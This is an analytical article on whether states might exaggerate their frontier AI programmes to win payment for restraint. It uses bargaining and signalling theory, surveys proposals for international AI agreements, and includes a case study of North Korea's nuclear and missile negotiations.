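# Strategic exaggeration of AI programmes by states seeking payment for restraint

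## What does it mean to pay a state to hold back on AI?

Some proposals for international agreements on AI would reward states for limiting or giving up the most advanced AI development. The reward might be money, technology, access to AI systems built elsewhere, or a promise of military protection. A state that receives such an offer knows more about its own AI programme than the state making the offer does. It also has a reason to exaggerate how large or advanced the programme is, or how determined it is to continue, since the other side will offer more to restrain a programme it fears more. Governments have had to deal with this strategic exaggeration when bargaining over nuclear weapons and missiles, and economists have studied similar problems in insurance and procurement.

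Here, holding back means limiting the development of frontier AI, which *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) defines as "general-purpose AI systems at the forefront of capabilities". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives a more measurable definition: general-purpose models trained with more computing power than any before them, which may also threaten national security. When Belfield wrote, that meant about 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of training. He estimated that by 2030 a single training run could take 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, with tens of millions of top-end chips, five gigawatts of electricity and a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Very few states could carry out such a run, though more could announce plans for one.

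Following the frontier costs less than staying at it, though. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, models actors who weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. Once somebody has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it falls as hardware and algorithms improve, so the number of actors who want it keeps growing even if policy stays the same. A coalition that wanted to buy restraint would probably face more candidates each year, and a state's claim to be one of them would sound more plausible.

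A restraint payment is any benefit that a state gets for limiting its development of frontier AI or for not developing it at all. The payer is the state or coalition that provides the benefit. The benefit can be something other than money, such as a security guarantee, or permission to import advanced chips if the state would lose that permission by going ahead. Restraint can range from letting inspectors test a model before release to training no large models at all, which should require a much larger payment.

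*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes a collective action problem. All states may gain if all follow common safety rules, but each may do better by ignoring them, and a state with a young AI industry may stay out for fear of stunting it. A benefit that only members receive, such as payment, gives states more reason to join.

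How large the benefit has to be depends on the state's reservation price, the smallest benefit for which it would accept restraint. Suppose a state expects a value U<sub>out</sub> from carrying on outside the agreement and a value U<sub>in</sub> from signing without any payment. Its reservation price is then

r = U<sub>out</sub> − U<sub>in</sub>

or zero, if signing is already the better choice. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets out what goes into such a decision when two states are racing: the chance of winning, the value of winning, and the chance that the race ends in catastrophe. A state that is far ahead, prizes victory and thinks catastrophe unlikely will not want to join. But on plausible values for the other two terms, even a state with an 80% chance of winning may prefer the treaty. Where it does not, the state that is behind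 could offer concessions until the leader is willing. In that case the weaker party pays the stronger, whereas most of the proposals described below have the leaders paying everybody else.

### What a state can overstate

Private information is what a state knows about its own capability, intentions or reservation price that others cannot see. A state can exaggerate its programme by overstating what it is able to build, what it intends to build, or what the programme is worth to it. It can overstate one of these without overstating the others, and a payer would need different evidence for each.

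Capability is the most physical of them, because frontier training needs chips, buildings and power. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) judge that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip used as the common unit of computing capacity.) They think intelligence services can probably find sites a tenth of that size, and are unsure about sites of 1,000. So if a state claims an enormous programme and satellite images show no building large enough to house it, the claim is doubtful. The state can reply that the site is still being planned, or that its researchers have found a way to manage with fewer chips. The second reply is not obviously false, since Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level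 of capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year.

A state's intentions are harder to infer from its physical facilities. O'Keefe points out that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium does, so a large data centre is weak evidence of a plan to train frontier models there. It may be used to run other people's models for banks and hospitals. A government may also not have decided what it wants, in which case there is no settled intention to discover, but the government can easily talk as if it had one.

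A state can also exaggerate how much it values its programme. It might be able to build frontier AI, and fully intend to, yet still be willing to drop the project for a modest sum. It will naturally prefer to sound more attached than that, and it can draw on published arguments to do so. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Robinson, Segerie and colleagues, 2025) argues that a partnership of "bridge powers", states outside the two leaders, could feasibly produce frontier models and that doing so is essential to their sovereignty, growth and security. A government that believes this has a high reservation price, the lowest payment it would accept to stop, and a government that doesn't believe it can make the same argument to seek a larger payment. The racing model also suggests a less obvious tactic. Fear of catastrophe makes signing an agreement more attractive and so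 lowers the price a state would accept, so a state can raise its price by claiming not to be worried about AI risk at all.

Reservation prices can also change. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) advises the US government to support useful AI applications and access to them abroad, partly "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". If that worked, a state would have less reason to build its own systems and would need less compensation for not doing so. A rival supplier, by contrast, can raise the price. O'Keefe expects that his scheme might have to compete with technological aid from China on easier terms, and a state with a second offer can demand more.

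The harm to the payer also depends on what the state exaggerates. A payer overpays for real restraint when the state inflates only the worth of its programme, but gets nothing if the state falsely claims the capability or the intention to pursue one, because there was no programme to stop.

A serious state would pursue frontier AI if nobody paid it to hold back. A bluffer claims to have a frontier AI programme but would not or could not carry it through. Both definitions depend on what the state would do without payment, which nobody can observe once it has been paid. A state that signs, takes the money and builds nothing looks the same whether it gave up a real project or an imaginary one. The payer can't find out by asking, because a bluffer would give the same answer as a serious state.

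### Who has proposed rewards for restraint

O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" is the most explicit about compensation. The name recalls "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to spread civilian nuclear technology under international control. Member states would regulate their own frontier AI to a common safety standard, share its benefits, and keep chips and cloud computing from non-members that might undercut them. The states that would otherwise gain most from AI would pay, and the main recipients would be members in the Global South. Recipients could choose among subsidised use of frontier models, help adapting models to local needs, reserved computing capacity for running them, training and institution-building, and cash. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

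O'Keefe worries that a state might collect shared chips or model weights (a model's trained parameters) and then leave with them. He does not discuss a state that exaggerates its programme beforehand. Yet he wants likely recipients "in the driver's seat" when the parties decide what the benefits should be, because needs differ and recipients know their own. That is reasonable, but a state would also use those discussions to say what it wants in exchange for holding back. The risk of exaggeration is smaller than this suggests, because most of the benefits would go to states with no frontier programme to give up, as compensation for the burdens of regulation. It would grow if members began to ask for more based on what they could otherwise build.

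Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" relies on a single inducement, access to advanced chips. Only states with certified frontier regulation could import these chips, which states need to train frontier models and to run them on a large scale. The restraint he asks for is fairly mild, because states would accept oversight of frontier training but would not have to abandon it.

The GovAI report surveys options rather than proposing a single scheme. Dennis and colleagues define benefit sharing as efforts to widen international access to AI's economic or social benefits. They divide it into sharing resources (computing power, data, skilled people), access to finished systems, and financial proceeds. They discuss much of this as development policy, unrelated to restraint. But they also suggest making benefits conditional on joining safety agreements, and one passage describes something very close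 to a restraint payment. Frontier states could promise useful technologies and part of their windfall to states behind them, which might then gain more by cutting their own AI investment than by entering a risky race.

Dennis and colleagues add the condition that the promise must be credible. They worry that payers could renege and leave recipients dependent on help that has stopped. They also warn that shared technology could narrow a lagging state's gap with the leaders and tempt it into a race it would otherwise have skipped. Their five general challenges are that benefit sharing may prove redundant, intractable, dangerous, constrained by the leaders' other goals, or a tool of coercion. The list does not include recipients overstating their programmes. Dennis and colleagues examine the payer's credibility but do not question the recipient's account of what it would otherwise build.

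Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft treaty in November 2025 that would require much more. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, slightly less compute than was used for models near the state of the art in 2025. It would also monitor runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, restrict research that makes AI more capable, and inspect every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. The draft offers states no cash. Parties may keep, make and trade AI chips under supervision, while sales to non-parties would be refused by default, and the commentary calls this a positive incentive to join. It also mentions security and access to AI infrastructure as inducements, with sanctions where those are not enough.

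The MIRI draft covers cheating in far more detail than the other proposals, and nearly all of that detail concerns concealment. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they provide for registers, challenge inspections and protected whistleblowers. These measures are meant to find programmes that are larger than declared and were not designed for a state that declares more than it has.

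Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes a similar cap on training as given and asks when signatories should relax it and how they may leave. He proposes no payment and expects signatories to press other states to sign. He warns that an interested party might stage AI incidents to keep the limits in force, or try to meet only the letter of a condition for lifting them. He does not discuss inflated programmes, but his withdrawal clause might give them some leverage. He recommends four months' notice because an outsider could acquire enough chips for a training run at the limit and start to build, and signatories would need time to stay ahead. An outsider that convincingly appeared to be doing this could unsettle the agreement, and might hope to be offered payment to stop.

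No scheme that pays states to forgo frontier AI is in force. In July 2026, Finke described efforts towards any agreement to limit AI as "still in very early stages", and Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) says that major powers still lack the trust to set up a mutual verification regime, and recommends that they begin by exchanging information on data centres and capabilities. Governments do already spend money on sharing AI. Dennis and colleagues cite a US partnership that pledged $100 million for capacity-building and wider access in developing countries, but not in return for a promise to forgo building frontier models.

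### A numerical example

In an example with made-up numbers, a payer faces one state that is equally likely to be serious or a bluffer. Restraint is worth 16 to the payer if the state is serious, because it stops a real programme, and 0 if the state is a bluffer. The serious state's reservation price is 10. The bluffer's is 1, because even a state with nothing to give up must accept inspectors and loses the freedom to change its mind later.

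| | Serious state | Bluffer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | ½ | ½ |
| Value of its restraint to the payer | 16 | 0 |
| Reservation price | 10 | 1 |

Restraint costs the serious state 10 and is worth 16 to the payer, so any price between 10 and 16 leaves both better off, with a combined gain of 6. Restraint costs the bluffer 1 and gives the payer nothing, so no price can benefit both. A deal with the bluffer would only transfer money and leave the two sides worse off by 1 in total.

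If the payer could tell the two apart, it would offer a serious state 10 (or a shade more, to settle the matter) and a bluffer nothing. Its average gain would be

½ × (16 − 10) + ½ × 0 = 3.

The example simplifies in the payer's favour by assuming that the payer knows both reservation prices and is unsure only which kind of state it is dealing with. A serious state therefore cannot get 14 by pretending to be more attached to its programme than it is, as it might in a real negotiation. Only a bluffer can still profit by lying, because passing for serious raises its apparent reservation price from 1 to 10. The gain of 3 depends on the payer detecting that lie. If it cannot, a bluffer will also accept any single offer that a serious state would accept.

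## Why can a state not simply say what its programme is worth?

A serious state in that example has something true to tell the payer, and a deal with a combined gain of 6 depends on the payer believing it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) explained why such messages often fail. He treated war as a failed negotiation. War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that fight could have done better by agreeing on the same outcome beforehand.

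### Why states fight when a better deal exists

Suppose that states A and B dispute a territory they can divide, and give the whole of it a value of 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p and B wins all of it with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount c<sub>A</sub> and costs B an amount c<sub>B</sub>. On average, then, A can expect p − c<sub>A</sub> from a war, and B can expect 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub>. Both prefer peace if A's share of the territory, x, satisfies

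p − c<sub>A</sub> < x < p + c<sub>B</sub>

The distance between these limits is c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>, the total cost of the war, so as long as this is above zero there is a deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the sides can divide what they are disputing. He thinks the second assumption usually holds, because states can add money or other issues to a deal.

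In his example, two sides are dividing $100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each side $20. Fighting is therefore worth 50 − 20 = $30 to either side, so any split that gives A between $30 and $70 is better for both than war.

Bargaining can fail when A does not know B's costs. In the same example, suppose A thinks there is a three-in-four chance that war would cost B $20, and a one-in-four chance that B is more determined and would count the cost as only $5. A determined B expects $45 from fighting, so it will not let A have more than $55. A less determined B will let A have $70. If A demands $55, it is certain to get it. If A demands $70, it has a three-in-four chance of getting $70 and a one-in-four chance of a war worth $30 to it, for an average of $60. A therefore demands $70 and accepts a one-in-four risk of a war that neither side wants.

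B can't prevent this by announcing its true costs, because a less determined B would also like A to demand $55 and would make the same announcement, so A learns nothing from it. Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. Fearon proved that in his model, unless A chooses its demands at random, it makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as if B had kept quiet. A's ignorance therefore explains the war only if B also has a reason to lie, since otherwise B could simply tell A its costs.

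His main historical case is the crisis of July 1914. On 18 July the German secretary of state, Jagow, wrote to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect in Berlin, because German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to issue such a warning whether or not it meant to fight.

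In 1904 Russia and Japan disagreed about their relative military strength. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at about even. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about the recent reforms of its own army. It might have won concessions by sharing this, but Russia had no reason to believe a bare claim, and a convincing explanation would have revealed Japan's plans. A state with a serious AI programme faces the same choice. It could prove much of the programme's worth by showing the payer how it trains its models, but those methods are part of what makes the programme valuable.

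### What carries over from war to payment

In a negotiation over restraint, the alternative to a deal is continued development. The state being asked to stop is in B's position, since it knows its own reservation price and the payer doesn't. Claiming strength raises the price, much as claiming resolve wins territory. The payer is in A's position and faces what Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls a risk-return trade-off: a larger offer is more likely to succeed but leaves the payer with less.

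The result about cheap talk also applies here. If the payer gave 10 to every state that said "we would build this anyway", a serious state would say so and just cover its reservation price. A bluffer would say the same and gain 9, because restraint costs it only 1. Neither kind loses by making the statement, so a payer that thought the two equally likely before hearing it should still think so afterwards.

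A state is more believable when it says which kind of benefit it prefers, because it has little reason to lie about that. If a government says it would rather have help with hospital software than chips of the same value, the payer can probably believe it. But talk cannot settle how much the state should receive. Fearon also allows that states may build reputations if they meet often enough in similar circumstances. Reputation may help less here, since a state might sell a given frontier programme only once.

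Other parts of the argument apply less well to AI programmes. War hurts both sides, so in Fearon's model there is always a deal that both would accept. Continued AI development may benefit the state doing it, so there may be no such deal, as with the bluffer in the example. A bluffer gets nothing if it tells the truth, whereas a weak state that does so before a war can still get a settlement.

A military crisis tests claims fairly fast, because if one state pushes ahead, the other must fight or back down. If a payer refuses a state that is bluffing about its AI programme, nothing much happens. It might take years without a frontier model before anyone could be confident that the programme was never real, and the bluffer has lost little by trying.

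Boasting can be dangerous, however, if a rival believes it. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about progress towards advanced AI matter more for stability than the true rate of progress. A state that appeared close to a breakthrough might invite sabotage or a preventive strike. This limits exaggeration, though probably only loosely, since a state can try to claim enough progress to be paid for restraint but not enough to provoke an attack.

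### Which actions could prove ambition?

If a serious state's statements are not believed, it can try doing something that a bluffer would not copy. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) separates two kinds of costly signal. A state sinks costs when it spends money it cannot recover whatever happens, as when it mobilises troops. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it fails to follow through, typically by making a public commitment that voters would punish it for breaking. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the second idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who suggested in the 1950s that states could make their commitments more credible by tying their own hands. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying their hands carries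 a greater risk of war.

Sunk costs work less well as a signal when the prize is a payment. Suppose the payer offers 13 to any state that first burns some money to show that it is serious. A serious state gives up a programme worth 10, so it gains 3 and will burn up to 3. A bluffer gives up a programme worth only 1, so it gains 12 and will burn up to 12. Any amount large enough to deter the bluffer would therefore also deter the serious state. Changing the payment does not help, because the bluffer always gives up less and so always gains more. In a territorial crisis, the determined state will spend more because it values the prize more, but here both kinds of state value the money equally.

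#### Chip purchases

If the payer pays a serious state to stop after it has bought chips, neither that state nor a bluffer can use their chips for frontier training. Buying chips then loses its apparent advantage over burning money, which was that a serious state wanted the chips anyway. Suppose either state would lose 3 by reselling a cluster of chips after signing. If the payer always pays 13 to a state with a cluster, the serious state breaks even and the bluffer is still 9 ahead.

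The serious state has an advantage over the bluffer only when the payer refuses. It then uses the cluster as planned, while the bluffer receives no payment and has to sell its cluster at a loss of 3. To deter a bluffer that stands to gain 12, the payer would have to refuse at least three times in four, and it would turn away serious states as well. Fearon reached a similar conclusion about crises, in which states may be able to reveal their resolve only by running a real risk of war.

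Chips add capability, which is a further complication. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, makes the same point about mobilisation, which costs money but also improves a state's chances of winning. Once he includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible even when everyone behaves rationally. A government that bought a large cluster to impress a payer would have moved some way towards having a serious programme, whatever it had intended.

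*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two kinds of signal to Fearon's. Installment costs are fixed expenses that fall due in the future, such as the wages of a permanent research staff. Reducible costs are expenses that a state pays now but can recover by carrying out its threat or promise. A cluster fits fairly well, because the state recovers the expense if it goes on to train models. In Quek's experiments, sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs made a signal more credible only when the costs were high, but reducible costs did so even when they were low. If payers react the same way, they may find a modest chip purchase more convincing than the arithmetic above justifies.

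#### Training runs

A large training run is better evidence of capability, because the payer can test the model that comes out of it. But the state would have to reveal the model or let inspectors in. Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume as Mueller, doubts that outside observers could tell what a data centre's computing power is being used for. A successful run is weaker evidence of the state's intentions. It shows that the state was able and willing to pay for that run, but not that it would pay for the next one, which may cost ten times as much. A payer that waits for this evidence also allows some of the development it wanted to prevent.

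#### Public pledges

A leader might pledge never to surrender the national AI programme. Accepting payment would then break the pledge and cause political damage at home. If this damage amounts to a loss of 4 for either kind of state, the reservation prices in the example rise from 10 and 1 to 14 and 5. The payer must now offer 14 to get the serious state to sign, and a bluffer that accepts the same offer still gains 9. The pledge has raised the price without showing which kind of state the payer faces. It has also cut the combined gain from a real deal from 6 to 2, and if breaking the pledge did more than 6 in damage, a real deal would be impossible.

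A pledge to finish a frontier model by a certain date, with a penalty for failure, would be more informative. The serious state expects to pay no penalty, because it will either sign a deal or build the model. The bluffer would incur the penalty if the payer refused a deal. At a price of 13, a penalty of 36 would be enough to deter the bluffer if the payer refused one time in four, which is much less wasteful than refusing three times in four. But somebody has to impose the penalty, and voters seem unlikely to remove a government for failing to complete a training run.

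A state may also try to prove its ambition by refusing to make concessions in the negotiations. Fearon knew of no clear case in which an opponent's tough stand convinced leaders that it was militarily stronger than they had thought, although they often revised their view of its willingness to fight. Payers may well reason the same way, so holding out could persuade them that a state is attached to its programme without reducing their doubts about whether it can build anything.

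### The mirror image: proving moderation

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study a state with the opposite problem. They suppose that AI might give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get its way in every field indefinitely. Rivals that feared for their survival might attack before this happened, so the United States would want to prove that it would leave them alone even if it could crush them. Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's signalling games, in which a state tries to show resolve, to a state trying to show restraint.

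In their game, the state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, and its rival decides whether to start a preventive war. If there is no war, the state gains its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Suppose each side would lose 5 in a war, and exploiting the advantage would be worth 20 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained state will spend up to 5 on a signal that avoids the war. The aggressive state will spend up to 25, because avoiding the war also preserves its chance of gaining the 20. The rival therefore cannot use sunk costs to tell them apart, because the aggressive state, which it wants to weed out, has more to gain by passing the test. Burning money could not separate the bluffer from the serious state for the same reason.

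Tied hands do better in this game, but in a different way. If exploiting the advantage would bring a penalty of at least 20, even an aggressive state has no reason to do it. Both kinds of state accept the penalty clause and then behave well, so the rival can live in peace without learning which kind it faces. A payer does need to know which kind it faces, because it gains only from a serious state's restraint. A penalty that makes both kinds behave alike therefore solves the problem of proving moderation but not the problem of proving ambition.

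Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary penalties would be large enough, since a state with overwhelming power could ignore its reputation. They suggest that the United States might place chips in another country, which could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. They regard private diplomatic assurances as a standard example of cheap talk, though they think years of consistent statements would be some evidence, if weak, of what a government wants.

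They also point out that a state's aims can change. In their model, the rival attacks despite a convincing signal if the probability that the state will turn aggressive is greater than the cost of war divided by the rival's loss from being exploited. If the cost of war is 5 and the loss is 50, a probability above 10% is enough. Evidence of ambition goes out of date in the same way. A state may be serious about its programme when it signs, then elect a government that would have cancelled it without payment, and the payer would still be paying.

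### Are broken promises the bigger problem?

All of this assumes that deals fail because of what the payer does not know. But states often fail to reach deals even when they understand each other perfectly, because neither trusts the other to keep its side. Fearon calls this a commitment problem and treats it as a separate cause of war. A state that is growing stronger may promise to ask for no more than it does today, but once it is stronger it will have good reason to ask for more. Its rival can foresee this and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

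Powell argues that explanations based on private information leave much about war unexplained. After a few years of civil war, both sides usually have an accurate idea of each other's strength and determination, yet many such wars last much longer. Britain in the 1930s was at first unsure what Hitler wanted, and went to war after it had become more certain that no concession it could accept would satisfy him. Powell sees a large, rapid shift in power as common to several kinds of conflict. Such a shift gives the side that gains power a reason to break earlier promises. He still thinks private information explains important features of many conflicts.

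Paying for restraint could easily run into this kind of problem. Suppose the serious state's programme is worth 10 over two years, and the payer promises 6 a year to stop it. After a year without frontier work, the state's researchers have left and its chips are out of date, so holding back for the second year costs it only 2. The payer now has no reason to offer more than 2. A state that foresees this expects only 8 in total, less than its programme is worth, so it turns the deal down, even though both sides know all the numbers and 12 would have satisfied them both. The payer could pay most of the money in the first year, but then the state might take it and secretly continue the programme.

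The form of payment matters too. Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands in 1939, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. Chips and advanced models pose a somewhat similar risk, and Dennis and colleagues warn that shared technology might tempt a lagging state into the race. But such transfers can also reassure the recipient, since the payer can't easily take back what it has handed over. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" in a similar way. A power that gained territory let its rivals gain some as well, so that they would have less reason to attack it.

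The commitment problem is more serious the more power AI would shift. Fearon argues in his chapter in the Kreps and colleagues volume that advanced AI is unlikely to let any state disarm a nuclear-armed rival or build a reliable defence against one. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state could give up frontier AI without depending on the payer for its survival. States without nuclear weapons would be at greater risk, since he expects AI to improve conventional forces that could be used against them.

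The objection is strong, but it adds a second problem for the payer without removing the first, and measures against one can make the other worse. Paying early reassures a serious state that fears the payer will renege, but a bluffer would also ask for early payment. Inspectors can check that a state has not restarted its programme, but a bluffer will pass every inspection because it has no programme to restart.

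## Did North Korea exaggerate its programmes, and was it paid for it?

From the early 1990s North Korea bargained with the United States over what it should receive for holding back its nuclear and missile programmes. It has since tested nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles, and foreign inspectors and scientists have visited several of its sites. Researchers can therefore compare much of what it claimed, or let others believe, with what it had.

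### The Agreed Framework

The earliest bargaining was over a programme that certainly existed. *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Niksch, 2001), a briefing for the US Congress, describes a small reactor at Yongbyon that could produce enough plutonium for about one bomb a year. Two much larger reactors were under construction, and the chief US negotiator, Robert Gallucci, said they could have supplied nearly 30 bombs a year. Satellite photographs reportedly showed no power lines attached to the reactors, so generating electricity was not a convincing reason for building them.

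At first, North Korea tried to make this programme look smaller than it was. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of U.S.-North Korean Nuclear and Missile Diplomacy, 1985-2022* (2022) reports that North Korea declared some 90 grams of plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1992, and that inspectors soon found signs it had separated more. They asked to see two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. In May 1994 it began removing 8,000 fuel rods from the small reactor without inspectors present. The rods held enough plutonium for four or five weapons.

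Outsiders could only guess how much plutonium the North had already separated. State Department officials estimated six to eight kilograms, and Japanese intelligence estimated 16 to 24. The North had a reason to leave this uncertain. *Normalization by Other Means* (Lawrence 2020), a study of the negotiations, reports that North Korean negotiators complained that US demands would leave their country "naked". They wanted to delay the special inspections until work on new reactors had built some trust.

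The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea would freeze and later dismantle its reactors and its reprocessing plant, which separated plutonium from used fuel. In return it would receive two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making weapons material, and it would receive fuel oil until the first one was ready. The United States also promised to move towards normal political and economic relations. Together with South Korea and Japan, it founded a consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), to supply the reactors and the oil.

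| | What the parties agreed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Small reactor and reprocessing plant | North Korea freezes them, then dismantles them | They stood idle for eight years, and North Korea then restarted them |
| Two larger reactors | North Korea stops building them, then dismantles them | Work stopped and never resumed |
| Two light-water reactors | 2,000 megawatts in total by 2003 | KEDO poured the first foundations in August 2002 and finished neither reactor |
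| Heavy fuel oil | 500,000 tons a year from 1996 | KEDO often delivered late, and stopped in November 2002 |
| Relations | Movement towards normal ties | The United States eased some sanctions in 2000 |

In October 2002 a US envoy, James Kelly, told North Korean officials that Washington knew of a secret programme to enrich uranium, which is another route to a bomb. The United States announced that the officials had admitted it, but North Korea denied that they had. KEDO stopped the oil shipments the next month. By the end of February 2003 North Korea had expelled the inspectors, withdrawn from the NPT and restarted the small reactor.

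Lawrence estimates that North Korea gave up more than 98% of its emerging capacity to produce plutonium during the freeze, because its two unfinished reactors fell into ruin. US allies had by then invested nearly $2 billion in the first light-water reactor. North Korea's programme at Yongbyon was therefore serious, and the payers got real restraint there, but the North secretly pursued uranium enrichment.

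North Korea's statements about finished weapons are harder to believe. In April 1996, according to a Japanese newspaper that Niksch cites, a North Korean official told the State Department that South Korea and Japan would have to deal with four nuclear-armed missiles if they did not send food. US agencies believed at the time that the North had enough plutonium for one or two bombs, and it did not begin to deploy a missile that could reach Japan until late 1998. The story rests on one newspaper's report, but if it is true, the threat was probably a bluff.

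In April 2003 North Korea told US diplomats that it had nuclear weapons, and that November its ambassador in London said it had a workable device. It backed these claims with some evidence in January 2004, when it admitted Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, to Yongbyon. In his testimony to the US Senate, *An Update on North Korean Nuclear Developments*, Hecker quotes a vice minister who promised "enough access to have good knowledge". Sigal and von Hippel (2023), reviewing Hecker's book *Hinge Points*, write that his hosts showed him a jar with a small amount of plutonium metal. That was good evidence that North Korea could make the material, but not that it could make a bomb from it, and its first nuclear test, in 2006, fizzled.

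### Paying to look inside a tunnel

In 1999 the United States bargained over a site that turned out to contain no nuclear programme. The site, Kumchang-ri, is about 25 miles from Yongbyon. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile, *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, lists the grounds for suspicion. The military crew that had built Yongbyon was working at the site. It had dug out enough soil to make room for a reactor, and was building dams and a pipeline that might have cooled one. In late 1997 the US Defense Intelligence Agency reportedly wrote that the site "possibly could be a nuclear weapons-related facility by 2003". The findings leaked to American newspapers in August 1998. FAS's *Kumchangni* records that by October a South Korean opposition politician was claiming the North would soon have enough plutonium for eight to ten bombs a year.

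North Korean officials denied that the site was nuclear. They first said that it was for storing food, and later that it had to do with national security.

The timing still gave North Korea a strong bargaining position. On 31 August 1998 it launched a rocket over Japan, and some members of Congress were threatening to stop paying for the fuel oil. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection* explains that Congress would release the next $35 million only if the president could certify that the North was doing no nuclear work outside the 1994 Agreed Framework. The Clinton administration therefore needed to see the tunnels to save the agreement.

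North Korea asked for $300 million in return for access. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Move Closer on Site Access* reported in December 1998 that North Korea had dropped this demand, but a Foreign Ministry spokesman repeated it the following month, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 29 January, 1999*. He wanted cash, or "something" equivalent, for a single visit. By March the two sides were bargaining over food. The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 03 March, 1999* cites a Japanese news agency's report that the United States had offered 500,000 tons and North Korea wanted a million.

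Disarmament Diplomacy's *Calmer Waters in US-North Korea Relations* (1999) describes the demand a little differently, as compensation for the North if the site proved harmless. A state with a reactor underground would have gained nothing from those terms unless it could clear the site before the visitors came. So the demand was some evidence that the tunnels were empty, although it looked like extortion.

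The two governments announced a deal on 16 March 1999. North Korea would admit a US team in May, and the United States would take "a step to improve political and economic relations", which meant a project to increase potato production. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright denied having agreed to "compensation", according to the official statements printed in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US-North Korea Agreement on Suspect Site* (1999). The US government insisted that its food aid was humanitarian and had nothing to do with politics, but officials had already linked the food to site access in private briefings. Niksch, writing for Congress two years later, treats the food as given in exchange for the inspections. Benjamin Gilman, who chaired the House committee on international relations, said that the agreement "smacks of a 'food-for-access' deal" (Los Angeles Times, 1999).

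How much North Korea earned from the tunnels depends on what it would have received without them. The United States gave it about 600,000 tons of food in 1999, which NTI values at about $300 million, the sum North Korea had first asked for. But the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang* notes that the United States had also donated 500,000 tons in 1998, and the famine was real. If Washington would have given another 500,000 tons anyway, the tunnels earned North Korea only the remaining 100,000 tons, worth perhaps $50 million. If Congress would otherwise have cut off aid in anger, the tunnels earned it much more. The potatoes added little, since the first harvest was estimated at about 3,000 tons, most of it in poor condition, according to GAO's *Foreign Assistance*, a report by Congress's audit office.

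In May, fourteen Americans spent two days measuring and filming underground in North Korea, and found what the State Department called "an extensive, empty tunnel complex". Most of the walls were still bare rock, and the team saw no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The US government concluded that the tunnels were unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly designed for reprocessing, though substantial changes could make them usable. Sceptics pointed to extra traffic at the site before the visit and suspected that the North had moved things out. The State Department replied that construction was at too early a stage for anything but building equipment to be there. A second team found the site unchanged a year later, according to the *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

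North Korea therefore profited from suspicion rather than from a false claim. The suspicion came from American satellites and leaks, and North Korea only had to refuse to dispel it without payment. Nothing suggests that it dug the tunnels for this purpose. The United States also benefited, since the visit it received in return for food helped keep the freeze at Yongbyon in place for another three years. Gilman worried that other governments would learn to charge for inspections they ought to allow anyway.

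### A billion dollars a year for missile exports

North Korea also sought payment for ending its missile exports. It reportedly asked for compensation at its first missile talks with the United States, in 1996. In June 1998 it openly admitted to exporting missiles, and said that if the United States wanted the sales to stop, it should lift its embargo and compensate North Korea for the losses. Press reports in 1999 put the demand at $3 billion over three years. In July 2000 North Korea again asked for $1 billion a year.

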